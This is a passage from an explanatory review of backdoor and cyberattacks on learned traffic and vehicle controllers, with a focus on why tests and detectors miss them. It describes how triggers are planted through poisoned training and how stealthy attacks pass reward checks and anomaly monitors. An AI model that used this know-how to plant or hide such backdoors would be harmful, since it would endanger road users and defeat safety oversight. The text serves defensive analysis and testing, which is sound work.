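A longer time gap or a stronger reaction makes a line of cars more stable. With the study's values ($k_1 = 0.05$, $k_2 = 0.10$, $\tau = 2.5$ s), the left side of the stability condition is only 0.81, so this cruise control is not string stable and enlarges waves even without an attack. It would need a time gap of about 4.6 seconds to avoid this. *Compromised ACC vehicles can degrade current mixed-autonomy traffic performance while remaining stealthy* (Gunter, Li and colleagues, 2021) reports that tests had not found any commercially available adaptive cruise control to be string stable.

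The attack adds $\delta v$ to the commanded acceleration, which is equivalent to shortening the desired time gap by $\delta/k_1$ seconds. Wang, Shang and Stern simulated 40 vehicles on a 1,400-metre ring, eight of them with adaptive cruise control, and attacked four of the eight. The table shows the resulting time gap for each $\delta$ and how often the time to collision fell below two thresholds.

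| $\delta$ (per second) | Resulting time gap (s) | Time to collision below 1.5 s | Time to collision below 4 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.04 | 1.7 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.06 | 1.3 | 0% | 0.01% |
| 0.08 | 0.9 | 0.03% | 0.06% |
| 0.10 | 0.5 | 0.05% | 2% |
| 0.12 | 0.1 | 0.09% | 4% |

Rear-end collisions occurred at 0.10. The attacked cars still had a target gap of 21.5 metres at standstill, so the shorter time gap probably doesn't fully explain the collisions. The controller also responds weakly to a slower car ahead, adding only 0.5 m/s² of braking when closing in at 5 m/s.

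A negative $\delta$ lengthens the time gap, to 4.5 seconds at −0.10. The waves shrink, but the road carries fewer vehicles because each attacked car takes up more of it. The attack looks like cautious driving, and a monitor that checks only for waves would miss it.

False measurements that exaggerated the difference in speed between the car and its leader unexpectedly made traffic smoother, because they had the same effect as raising $k_2$. Exaggerating the gap made the waves worse.

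*Assessing Cybersecurity Risks and Traffic Impact in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (Silwal, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar division on an open road, in a simulation of nine connected vehicles in a single lane with a desired speed of 10 m/s. When false data made the vehicles ahead appear 80 metres further away, the fifth car sped up and hit the fourth 53 seconds after the attack began. It also crashed when the attack hid the vehicles ahead. Forcing it to brake at 2 m/s² for ten seconds caused no collision, but the sixth car took 11.4 seconds longer than the normal 75 seconds to reach the 600-metre mark.

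The simulated cars reacted instantly. Real drivers react after a delay, so the same braking would be more likely to cause a growing wave or a collision further back.

### On a freeway with several lanes

*An Analytical Framework for Modeling and Synthesizing Malicious Attacks on ACC Vehicles* (2024) simulates ten vehicles travelling at 21 m/s on an open road and shows what happens to a traffic wave after an attack ends. The attack falsifies the second car's measurements for 30 seconds. In the harshest of three attacks designed to look like plausible driving, the car's measured gap to the car ahead is only a tenth of the real one. The normal gap at that speed is about 57 metres, so the car registers less than 6 metres and starts to brake at about 1 m/s².

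The disturbance reached the cars behind and lasted well after the attack ended. Estimated fuel use rose for the attacked car and on average across that car and the eight behind it, and harsher attacks raised it more. Of three further attacks that ignored the limits on plausible driving, one brought the car to a complete stop and two caused rear-end collisions. A line of ten vehicles is too short to show whether the disturbance would eventually grow or fade.

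In a more realistic test, Gunter and colleagues modelled almost 3 kilometres of a busy US interstate with four to five lanes, ramps and lane changes. A fifth of the vehicles used adaptive cruise control, and between 5% and 20% of those were compromised, which is 1% to 4% of all traffic. The compromised cars braked at random moments, either at 0.25 m/s² for 5 seconds, 0.5 m/s² for 7.5 seconds, or 1 m/s² for 10 seconds.

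In light and medium congestion, the two weaker attacks had little effect. The strongest reduced average speed by up to about 7% in medium congestion but hardly changed throughput. In heavy congestion, all three attacks reduced throughput, by up to 3%, or almost 300 vehicles an hour. Their effect on speed was unclear, perhaps because heavy traffic already has waves without an attack.

These losses are small compared with those on the ring, where traffic came to a halt. The weakest attack lowers a car's speed by at most 1.25 m/s, and on the freeway it mattered only in heavy congestion. On the ring, traffic jammed after the backdoored car's recorded speed fell by less than 1 m/s. The comparison is rough, since the car on the ring braked harder and had been smoothing the traffic until then, but it suggests that the ring results overstate the harm one car can do.

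A loss of a few percent still adds up on a busy road. Gunter and colleagues estimated that the worst attack in medium congestion cost commuters 307 dollars per kilometre of road per hour, valuing travel time at 14 dollars an hour. That is about 22 hours of lost time.

Losses are much larger when more vehicles are compromised. In *Detecting stealthy cyberattacks on adaptive cruise control vehicles*, Li, Shang and colleagues (2023) attacked half of the cruise-control cars on a ring with 20 vehicles. Random changes to the acceleration substantially reduced the road's capacity, but false or delayed measurements hardly affected it. The attack on acceleration is the closest to a backdoor, which also produces a wrong command from correct measurements.

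The size of the capacity loss is less certain. When every car used cruise control, the attack reduced capacity to 750 vehicles per hour. The paper gives the capacity without an attack as 1,250 in one place and 1,100 in another, so the loss was either 40% or 32%. When 60% of cars used cruise control, the paper reports a drop from 1,900 to 1,100. This drop is probably overstated, because 1,900 is also the figure for traffic without any cruise control, and the same simulations show capacity falling as more cars use it.

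### Spotting a compromised car from outside

Traffic operators have little data on individual cars. Sensors in the road surface count vehicles and measure average speeds, which can reveal a jam but not which car caused it. Gunter and colleagues therefore tested a detector that uses GPS speeds from phones. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs its input, on simulated traffic without attacks. The detector flagged a car if the error in reconstructing its speed record exceeded the largest error on the training data.

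The detector caught less than 3% of compromised cars in eight of the nine combinations of congestion and attack strength. In the ninth, which was the strongest attack in light traffic, it caught 11%. It wrongly flagged between 0% and 2% of normal cars. With the strongest attack in medium congestion, where average speed fell most, the detector flagged 2.4% of compromised cars and 2% of normal ones, so an alarm gave the operator almost no information about whether a car was compromised.

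Li and colleagues report much better results from a detector that uses gaps and accelerations as well as speeds. The detector uses a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce realistic driving records and another learns to tell them from real ones. After training on normal traffic, it looks for the generated record that best matches each new one and raises an alarm if the match is poor. Its detection rate for attacked samples was 1.00 to two decimal places, and its overall accuracy was 84% to 91%.

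The detector raises too many false alarms. Between 75% and 85% of the samples it flagged were real attacks. If half the test samples came from attacked cars, which fits the reported accuracy, it also flagged between 18% and 33% of the normal samples. In traffic where one car in 100 is compromised, even the best version would raise about 17 false alarms for every correct one.

The attacks were also probably easy to recognise. Two of the three types added random noise to the car's acceleration or measurements, and Wang, Shang and Stern point out that machine learning can detect such noise well. A backdoor's wrong command is short and smooth, so a detector that recognises noisy driving may miss it.

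Longer and harder braking is easier to detect, but the car that caused the disruption is then difficult to distinguish from the cars it held up. Gunter and colleagues simulated a car that braked at 1.5 m/s² for up to 35 seconds and came to a standstill. The detector flagged both that car and the cars stuck behind it. An observer with data on every vehicle could identify the car responsible because it was at the front of the flagged group, but an observer with data on half the vehicles couldn't tell whether that car had been recorded at all.

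Roadside cameras like those in the 2022 highway test can provide the missing data on gaps and closing speeds, which an observer could use to judge whether a car had any reason to brake. An observer could see that the backdoored ring car braked hard when it hardly needed to brake at all. One such event proves little, since people also brake because of a distraction or something the camera can't see. If cars of one model repeatedly braked without need at similar speeds and gaps, the manufacturer would have good reason to examine their controller.

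Monitoring inside the car may also fail to detect an attack. Gunter and colleagues overwrote the cruise-control commands of a Toyota RAV4 on an isolated road, and the car braked at 1.7 m/s² from 40 mph to a standstill with nothing in front of it. Of two published detectors for the car's internal network, one caught 0.1% of the false messages and the other caught none, because they check the order and timing of messages but not their content. A backdoored controller sends its wrong commands from the proper device at the proper time, so such detectors would presumably miss it too.

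### A traffic signal that serves one car

A backdoored car depends on the drivers behind it to spread the harm, whereas a backdoored traffic signal directly affects everyone at the intersection. Learned signal controllers normally set the lights to reduce the waiting time of all vehicles around an intersection. In *Backdoor attacks against deep reinforcement learning based traffic signal control systems*, the attacker triggers the backdoor by driving in a special way, and the controller then sets the lights to reduce only the attacker's waiting time. Without the trigger, the backdoor has a negligible effect on the signal's operation.

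The attacker gets through the junction faster, but other vehicles wait longer. If 20 vehicles on the cross street each wait an extra 20 seconds, the total delay is almost seven minutes, although the attacker may have saved only a few seconds. Queues from one junction can also block the next.

Hand-written limits would reduce some of this harm. A maximum red time caps how long the other drivers wait, and a separate safety device that prevents conflicting green lights would keep the backdoor from causing collisions between crossing vehicles. An operator could also search the signal's records for moments when it gave one car priority over a long queue. Emergency vehicles and buses sometimes get such priority legitimately, so the operator would have to exclude them first.

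### Messages between vehicles

Connected vehicles can receive data about traffic they cannot see. In Silwal and colleagues' simulation, each car receives the positions and speeds of up to three vehicles ahead. It calculates a suitable acceleration for itself in response to each vehicle and uses the lowest. An attacker who wants the car to speed up therefore has to falsify the data on all of those vehicles, but one false report of a stopped vehicle is enough to slow it down. The rule protects well against crashes but does little to prevent congestion. Silwal and colleagues assumed that the attacker controlled the car's own sensors. Radar outside the attacker's control would expose a false gap to the car directly ahead, but it may not detect the vehicles beyond.

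*Conceptualizing and Modeling Communication-Based Cyberattacks on Automated Vehicles* (2025) describes other ways to interfere with messages. A car can receive old data, data meant for another vehicle, or data that make it overlook the cars in front and follow a more distant one. In the last case, the car adds up the gaps between the vehicles and treats the total as free road. The attacker has to keep interfering for as long as they want the car to misbehave.

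Messages could also trigger a backdoor, even if they are true. If the trigger is a certain combination of speeds among the vehicles ahead, an attacker could drive at one of those speeds and let the car report it accurately. A digital signature would confirm who sent the message, and the message would pass a plausibility check.

Messages could also let an attacker set off a backdoor in many cars at once, without having to drive directly in front of one car as the attacker on the ring did. A message reaches every connected vehicle within range, and a central server reaches the whole fleet. In the 2022 highway test, a server sent target speeds to the cars with learned controllers, so a trigger in those speeds could in principle have activated a backdoor in all of them together. The hand-written limits on each speed command would still have kept the cars from changing speed abruptly.

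Messages also add inputs. A tester could try every combination of inputs on the ring controller, but with messages there are soon too many. A more practical test is to replay recorded traffic with and without the messages and look for commands that differ sharply between the two runs when nothing in the traffic explains the difference.

### One bad agent in a team

Learned controllers can also train together through cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, in which agents share a goal and learn to rely on each other's behaviour. *A Spatiotemporal Stealthy Backdoor Attack against Cooperative Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* describes an attack that plants a backdoor in only one agent and harms the whole team through it. In tests on games such as StarCraft, not traffic, the attack succeeded in 91.6% of cases, and performance without the trigger changed by 3.7%.

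The attacker changes the backdoored agent's reward during training so that its behaviour makes its teammates perform worse. *BLAST* (2025) develops the same idea and calls it leverage, since one agent is enough to disrupt the system. Unlike in the ring attacks, an auditor with access to the training code could find the altered reward.

It isn't clear how well this would carry over to vehicles. A StarCraft team can lose because one unit fails at a critical moment, while automated cars spread along a highway to smooth traffic may lose only part of their effect if one fails. The risk is probably greater in a platoon, where automated vehicles follow each other closely under a shared control scheme. Gunter and colleagues describe earlier studies in which an attacker changed the control settings of a few vehicles and made a whole string-stable platoon unstable. In similar tests with ordinary adaptive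 cruise control, traffic was slower than if people had been driving. Those attackers altered the settings directly rather than poisoning any training.

A backdoor can also spread through shared training. In federated training, each vehicle learns from its own drives and sends updates to a server, which combines them into one controller for all the vehicles. *Cooperative Backdoor Attack in Decentralized Reinforcement Learning with Theoretical Guarantee* (2024) studies a related arrangement, in which agents exchange their learned policies directly. Several malicious agents each contribute a policy containing part of the backdoor, and an honest agent that learns from all of them acquires the complete backdoor. The attack works as well as one from a single source but is harder to detect.

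A fleet operator would face the same problem, although the study doesn't deal with vehicles. Checking each contribution separately could miss a backdoor that exists only in the combined controller, so the operator also has to test that controller before sending it to the cars.

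## Why normal performance scores miss the backdoor

Before sending a new controller to the cars, a fleet operator would normally run it in simulated traffic and compare its score with that of a controller known to work. Most of the backdoored controllers in the published experiments would pass this test. Ordinary test traffic rarely contains the trigger, and an attacker who controls the training can check that the controller passes the same test before handing it over.

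### Three runs on the ring

Wang and colleagues tested the backdoored controller from their single-lane crash attack while the attacker's car drove normally, and scored it by total reward. They switched the controller on at 100, 150 and 200 seconds and let it drive for 400 seconds each time. The backdoored controller averaged 468.198 and the clean one 469.210, a difference of 0.2%. For the congestion attack, they give no such figures and show only that the controller still clears the traffic waves.

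The three runs total 20 minutes of driving. Wang and colleagues don't report how much the scores varied, so the one-point difference could come from the backdoor or from chance, and a buyer would accept either controller based on these scores.

The score itself is also a poor measure of harm. At each step the reward is

$$r_t = \left[1-\frac{D_t}{v_{\text{des}}}\right]^+ + \left[1-\frac{C_t}{c}\right]^+ ,$$

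where $D_t$ is the typical (root-mean-square) difference between the vehicles' speeds and the desired speed $v_{\text{des}}$, $C_t$ is the typical change in speed since the last step, and $c$ is the largest possible change. The brackets count as zero if they are negative. When the whole ring stands still, the first term is 0, but the second is 1 because no vehicle is changing speed. Smooth traffic at 3.8 m/s also gets about 1 for the second term, and it gets little for the first because the desired speed is the speed limit.

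A total of 469 over 400 seconds suggests one reward per second, averaging about 1.17. On that assumption, a ring that never moved would score 400, only about 69 points less than smooth traffic. In the main crash run, the ring halted at 309 seconds. If the controller started at 100 seconds and scoring continued for the full 400, the crash would have lowered the total by about 33 points, or 7%. The loss would be larger if the simulator ended the run at the crash, but the published formula contains no penalty for a collision.

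The driving simulator MetaDrive penalises collisions only slightly. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, the penalty is 5 points for hitting another vehicle and 10 for leaving the road, while a clean COptiDICE agent scores 388 on the easy map. Most of the loss after a crash comes from the distance the car fails to cover, so a crash near the destination barely lowers the score. Testers should therefore count collisions and stopped vehicles separately from the reward.

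### A rare failure disappears in the average

Suppose that ordinary traffic produced the ring controller's trigger by chance in one run out of 1,000, and that this run lost its entire reward. The average would fall by

$$0.001 \times 468.2 \approx 0.47 \text{ points},$$

which is less than half of the difference that already separates the two controllers. With a loss of 33 points instead, the average would fall by 0.03.

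The worst run is more informative than the average, since a score of zero stands out among hundreds of scores near 468. But testers will see such a score only if the trigger happens to appear during testing. If each run has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing the trigger, a test of 1,000 runs has a 63% chance of including at least one triggered run, and a 95% chance requires about 3,000 runs.

If no run fails, the tester can put an upper limit on the failure rate. At 95% confidence, 1,000 runs without a failure mean that fewer than about 0.3% of such runs would fail. Three runs without a failure only rule out rates above 63%. However, the limit applies to the product of two probabilities:

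$$\mathbb{P}(\text{harm}) = \mathbb{P}(\text{trigger}) \times \mathbb{P}(\text{harm}\mid\text{trigger}).$$

A low product can mean that the controller handles the trigger state well or that the state rarely came up. A driver who deliberately produces the trigger raises the first factor, the chance that the state occurs, to nearly 1. The risk then roughly equals the second factor, the chance of a crash once the state occurs. On the ring, all 20 attempts ended in a crash. A million crash-free runs would lower the upper limit on the product to 0.0003% but would not measure the second factor.

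This reasoning also applies to accidental faults. When the fault is accidental, though, nobody is trying to create the one situation that the controller handles badly, so how often that situation occurs in ordinary traffic is a fair estimate of the risk.

### When the score did drop

The table compares what ordinary testing measured in the main experiments with what happened after the trigger.

| Case | Score without the trigger | Result with the trigger | Tests passed |
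|---|---|---|---|
| Ring road, crash attack | Reward 468.2 (clean controller: 469.2) | Crash in 20 of 20 runs | Average reward, clearing waves, two detectors |
| Ring road, congestion attack | Clears waves, no figure given | Jam in the published run | Clearing waves, two detectors |
| Driving policy with memory | Reward within 3.1% of the clean policy's | Crash in 98.5% to 100% of runs | Average reward, two detectors |
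| Offline agent, COptiDICE, easy map | Reward 368 (clean agent: 388) | Reward 8, failure in every run | Reward, failure rate |
| Offline agent, behaviour cloning, easy map | Reward 95 (clean agent: 211) | Reward 50, failure in 90% of runs | None |
| Cruise control, LQR | No figure given | Crash in 78% to 100% of runs, depending on the attacker's acceleration | Stability, search with Acero |

Burbano and colleagues point out that the cruise controllers have no standard score like a classifier's accuracy or a learning agent's reward. Engineers instead check that the car is stable and keeps a safe distance, and the attack was designed to preserve both.

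Behaviour cloning is the exception in the table. On the easy map, the backdoored agent earned less than half the reward of the clean one and failed in 33% of runs, compared with 21% for the clean agent. This may be because the attacker in the offline study only supplies data, so the effect on the score depends partly on chance. On the ring, the attacker retrains the network and can discard any version that scores badly. The drop could also come from one bad training run, since the backdoored agent scored slightly higher than the clean one on the medium and hard maps.

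A developer without a clean agent for comparison might not notice even a drop this large, because a reward of 95 is hard to judge alone and behaviour cloning was the weakest of the main algorithms anyway. The agent's reward of 219 on the hard map, more than twice its reward on the easy one, would be a clue.

Comparing the agents' paths distinguished backdoored agents from clean ones more clearly than comparing their rewards. The study measures the average displacement error, which is how far an agent's path departs from a clean agent's. The clean COptiDICE agent had errors of 0.28 to 0.37 on the three maps. When no trigger was present, the backdoored agents had errors of 0.92 to 1.65. These were three to five times as high as the clean agent's on the same map for all nine combinations of map and trigger, while the reward never fell by more than 8%.

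The displacement error isn't yet a proven backdoor detector, because two clean agents trained separately may also drive slightly different paths, and the study gives no figures for such a pair. If their errors were closer to 0.3 than to 1, the measure would be worth using, though it requires a clean agent for comparison.

### Do safety scores stay normal too?

Safe reinforcement learning trains a controller to respect safety limits as well as to complete its task, so testers can score the two separately. Jiang, Liu and Kong (2024), in *Backdoor Attacks on Safe Reinforcement Learning-Enabled Cyber–Physical Systems*, planted backdoors in controllers of this kind. They used simple simulated robots in Safety Gym, a set of benchmark tasks, and no road vehicles. In one task, the robot has to reach a goal while avoiding three hazards:

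$$\varphi = \mathbf{F}_{[0,T]}\,(d_g < r_g)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{G}_{[0,T]}\,(d_c > r_c).$$

The notation is the temporal logic used for the manoeuvre triggers. The robot's distance $d_g$ to the goal must fall below $r_g$ at some time before $T$, and its distance $d_c$ to the nearest hazard must stay above $r_c$ throughout. The training reward measures how well the robot meets this requirement.

The attacker interferes with 0.5% to 2% of the training steps. In one version of the attack, the trigger is a falsified reading from an acceleration sensor. In the other, the trigger is the robot coming within 0.3 distance units of an unsafe area. The second version is closer to the attacks on traffic because a real situation activates it.

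For the sensor trigger, Jiang and colleagues report that safety violations stayed low when nobody falsified the reading and were far less frequent than with the trigger, although they increased as the share of poisoned steps grew. A buyer would need a stricter comparison, against the violation rate of a clean controller.

The evidence is weaker for the trigger based on position. Jiang and colleagues show that the backdoored robot pursued its goal about as well as a clean one, but they measured this only outside the trigger states. The comparison therefore omits safety, which is half of the requirement, and the robot's behavior in the trigger states, where the fault occurs.

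Counting violations might have exposed this backdoor. Jiang and colleagues measured violation rates over 1,000 episodes and mention a rate of 60% for one of the position-triggered backdoors. They don't say that these episodes started near a hazard. If they were ordinary episodes, the controller would have failed a basic safety test. The hazards are part of the task, so the robot can easily come close to one without an attacker's help.

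A safety score stays normal only if the trigger is rare in the test runs. Calm traffic on the ring has wider gaps and smaller closing speeds than the crash trigger requires, so a tester who counted short times to collision would see few or none until someone deliberately created the trigger conditions. *PNAct* (2025), another study of backdoors in safe reinforcement learning, describes backdoors as harder to defend against than adversarial examples because the agent appears normal in ordinary conditions.

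### Checking every state of a small controller

A tester can scan the ring controller's three inputs for the crash trigger as well as for the congestion trigger, and a smaller range of gaps is enough. With both speeds between 0 and 10 m/s and gaps between 0 and 20 metres, all in steps of 0.1, the number of combinations is

$$101 \times 101 \times 201 = 2{,}050{,}401.$$

This is a calculation, not a published test, and Wang and colleagues don't describe trying it.

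For the crash attack, the tester would list every state where the controller accelerates even though the time to collision is below, say, 2 seconds. At the centre of the single-lane crash trigger, the time to collision is 1.16 seconds and the backdoor makes the controller accelerate at 0.66 m/s², so the sweep would find that state. Adding the minimum-braking formula would also catch states where the controller brakes too gently.

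If the trigger region extended 0.3 m/s and 0.3 metres to either side of its centre, it would contain 343 of the two million grid points. A random sample of 1,000 points would include any of them only about 15% of the time, but a full sweep would include them all. The sweep could still miss a region small enough to fit between the grid points, but such a region would be of little use to an attacker because no driver can hold a speed and a gap that precisely.

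The sweep needs only the controller's outputs, so a customer can run it without the training data. It will produce some false alarms, because a clean network may accelerate in states that were absent from its training data, such as driving at 10 m/s with a one-metre gap. The tester can start a simulation from each group of flagged states to see whether traffic could reach them. If it could, the controller needs fixing whether or not somebody planted the fault.

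#### Why the congestion attack needs a reference

A sweep for the congestion attack needs a clean or hand-written controller for comparison, especially if the planted braking is gentle. Even without a backdoor, a controller that smooths traffic should sometimes slow down early and let the gap grow, so that it can absorb a wave instead of passing it on.

At every grid point, the tester subtracts the reference controller's command from the suspect controller's. Two controllers without backdoors will probably differ slightly across wide areas, while a backdoor should appear as a small, isolated patch where the difference is large. A hand-written reference makes the patch harder to see because its normal driving differs more from the suspect controller's.

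#### Too many inputs, or a trigger spread over time

The two-lane ring controller receives five speeds and four gaps, covering its own car and the four nearest vehicles. With the same ranges and steps, these inputs have about $1.7 \times 10^{19}$ combinations. Testing them all at a million per second would take more than 500,000 years. Testing only ten values per input would reduce the total to a billion combinations and the time to about 17 minutes, but the steps would then be about 1 m/s and 2 metres, wide enough to miss the trigger.

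The offline driving agents receive 259 numbers, too many to test every combination, so a tester would have to vary the surrounding cars instead. The study chose each attacking car's starting position from 51 values and its speed from 31, which gives about 2.5 million set-ups for two cars. If each set-up took a tenth of a second to simulate, one processor would finish in about three days.

That search still requires the tester to guess what kind of manoeuvre the attacker had in mind, such as passing or braking. If the policy has memory and the tester resets that memory before each evaluation, even a complete sweep of single states would miss a trigger that builds up over several steps.

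The poisoned cruise controllers have few inputs, but no single command is far off, so the tester has to sweep frequencies instead of states.

### Proving a property for all states

Formal verification also covers the states between the grid points. The software takes a whole block of inputs, for example all speeds between 4.0 and 4.1 m/s and all gaps between 2.3 and 2.4 metres, and calculates limits that the network's output cannot exceed anywhere in the block. If even the highest possible output is sufficient braking, the block is safe. If not, the software divides it into smaller blocks and repeats the calculation. It eventually proves the property for the whole range, finds a state that violates it, or runs out of time.

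This procedure should find trigger states in a backdoored ring controller as violations of a rule such as "always brake hard enough to avoid the car ahead". The controller's network has three inputs and two hidden layers of 256 neurons, so verifying it is a fairly small problem. Unlike the sweep, verification requires the network's weights.

*NNV* (Tran, Yang and colleagues, 2020) presents a verification tool, with a neural adaptive cruise controller as a test case. Analysing a controller together with the car is harder than checking single commands, since every command changes the next state. The software has to calculate all the positions and speeds the cars could reach from a given set of starting conditions. The result is valid only for those starting conditions and the assumed behaviour of the car ahead. A proof for a leader that brakes steadily, for example, doesn't cover one that alternates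 between braking and accelerating.

Verification also needs a precise statement of what the controller should do. "Never hit the car ahead" is easy to write as a formula. "Don't start a traffic wave" is harder because it depends on how the drivers behind react, so the proof would have to include a model of their reactions and would be only as reliable as that model.

### Where the model and its data came from

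When a test can't cover all the inputs, a buyer can at least ask who had the opportunity to tamper. Others besides the supplier of the finished network may have had it. Jiang and colleagues suggest that an attacker could upload a manipulated simulator, and that a developer who trained a controller in it would end up with a backdoor.

Other agents used in training are also a risk. *Fox in the Henhouse*, presented at ICML 2026, describes an attack on developers who train their agents alongside third-party policies. The attacker acts only through those policies' legitimate interactions with the environment and has no access to the victim's rewards, observations or network. With 3% of the data corrupted, the attack success rate peaked above 90%, and the victim's returns fell by 80%. In traffic simulations, a similar risk would come from simulated drivers that are learned models from an outside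 source.

Burbano and colleagues recommend that developers audit their data sources, and that policymakers write guidelines that encourage stronger checks on where data come from. They have begun sharing a technical report on their attack with vehicle companies, industry bodies and regulators.

Existing rules cover part of this problem. UN Regulation No. 155 requires vehicle manufacturers to run a management system for cyber risks and to show how it deals with suppliers. A company that buys driving data or a trained network could reasonably treat both as supplier risks. ISO/PAS 8800, a 2024 specification on artificial intelligence and safety in road vehicles, includes guidance on the data used to develop such systems. It is voluntary unless a contract or regulator makes it binding.

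If a developer has records of which recordings, simulator and starting network went into a controller, it can replace the doubtful ones and retrain the controller. The retrained controller would provide the clean reference needed to check for the congestion attack. The records can't prove that the data are clean, because a dishonest supplier can sign a poisoned dataset.
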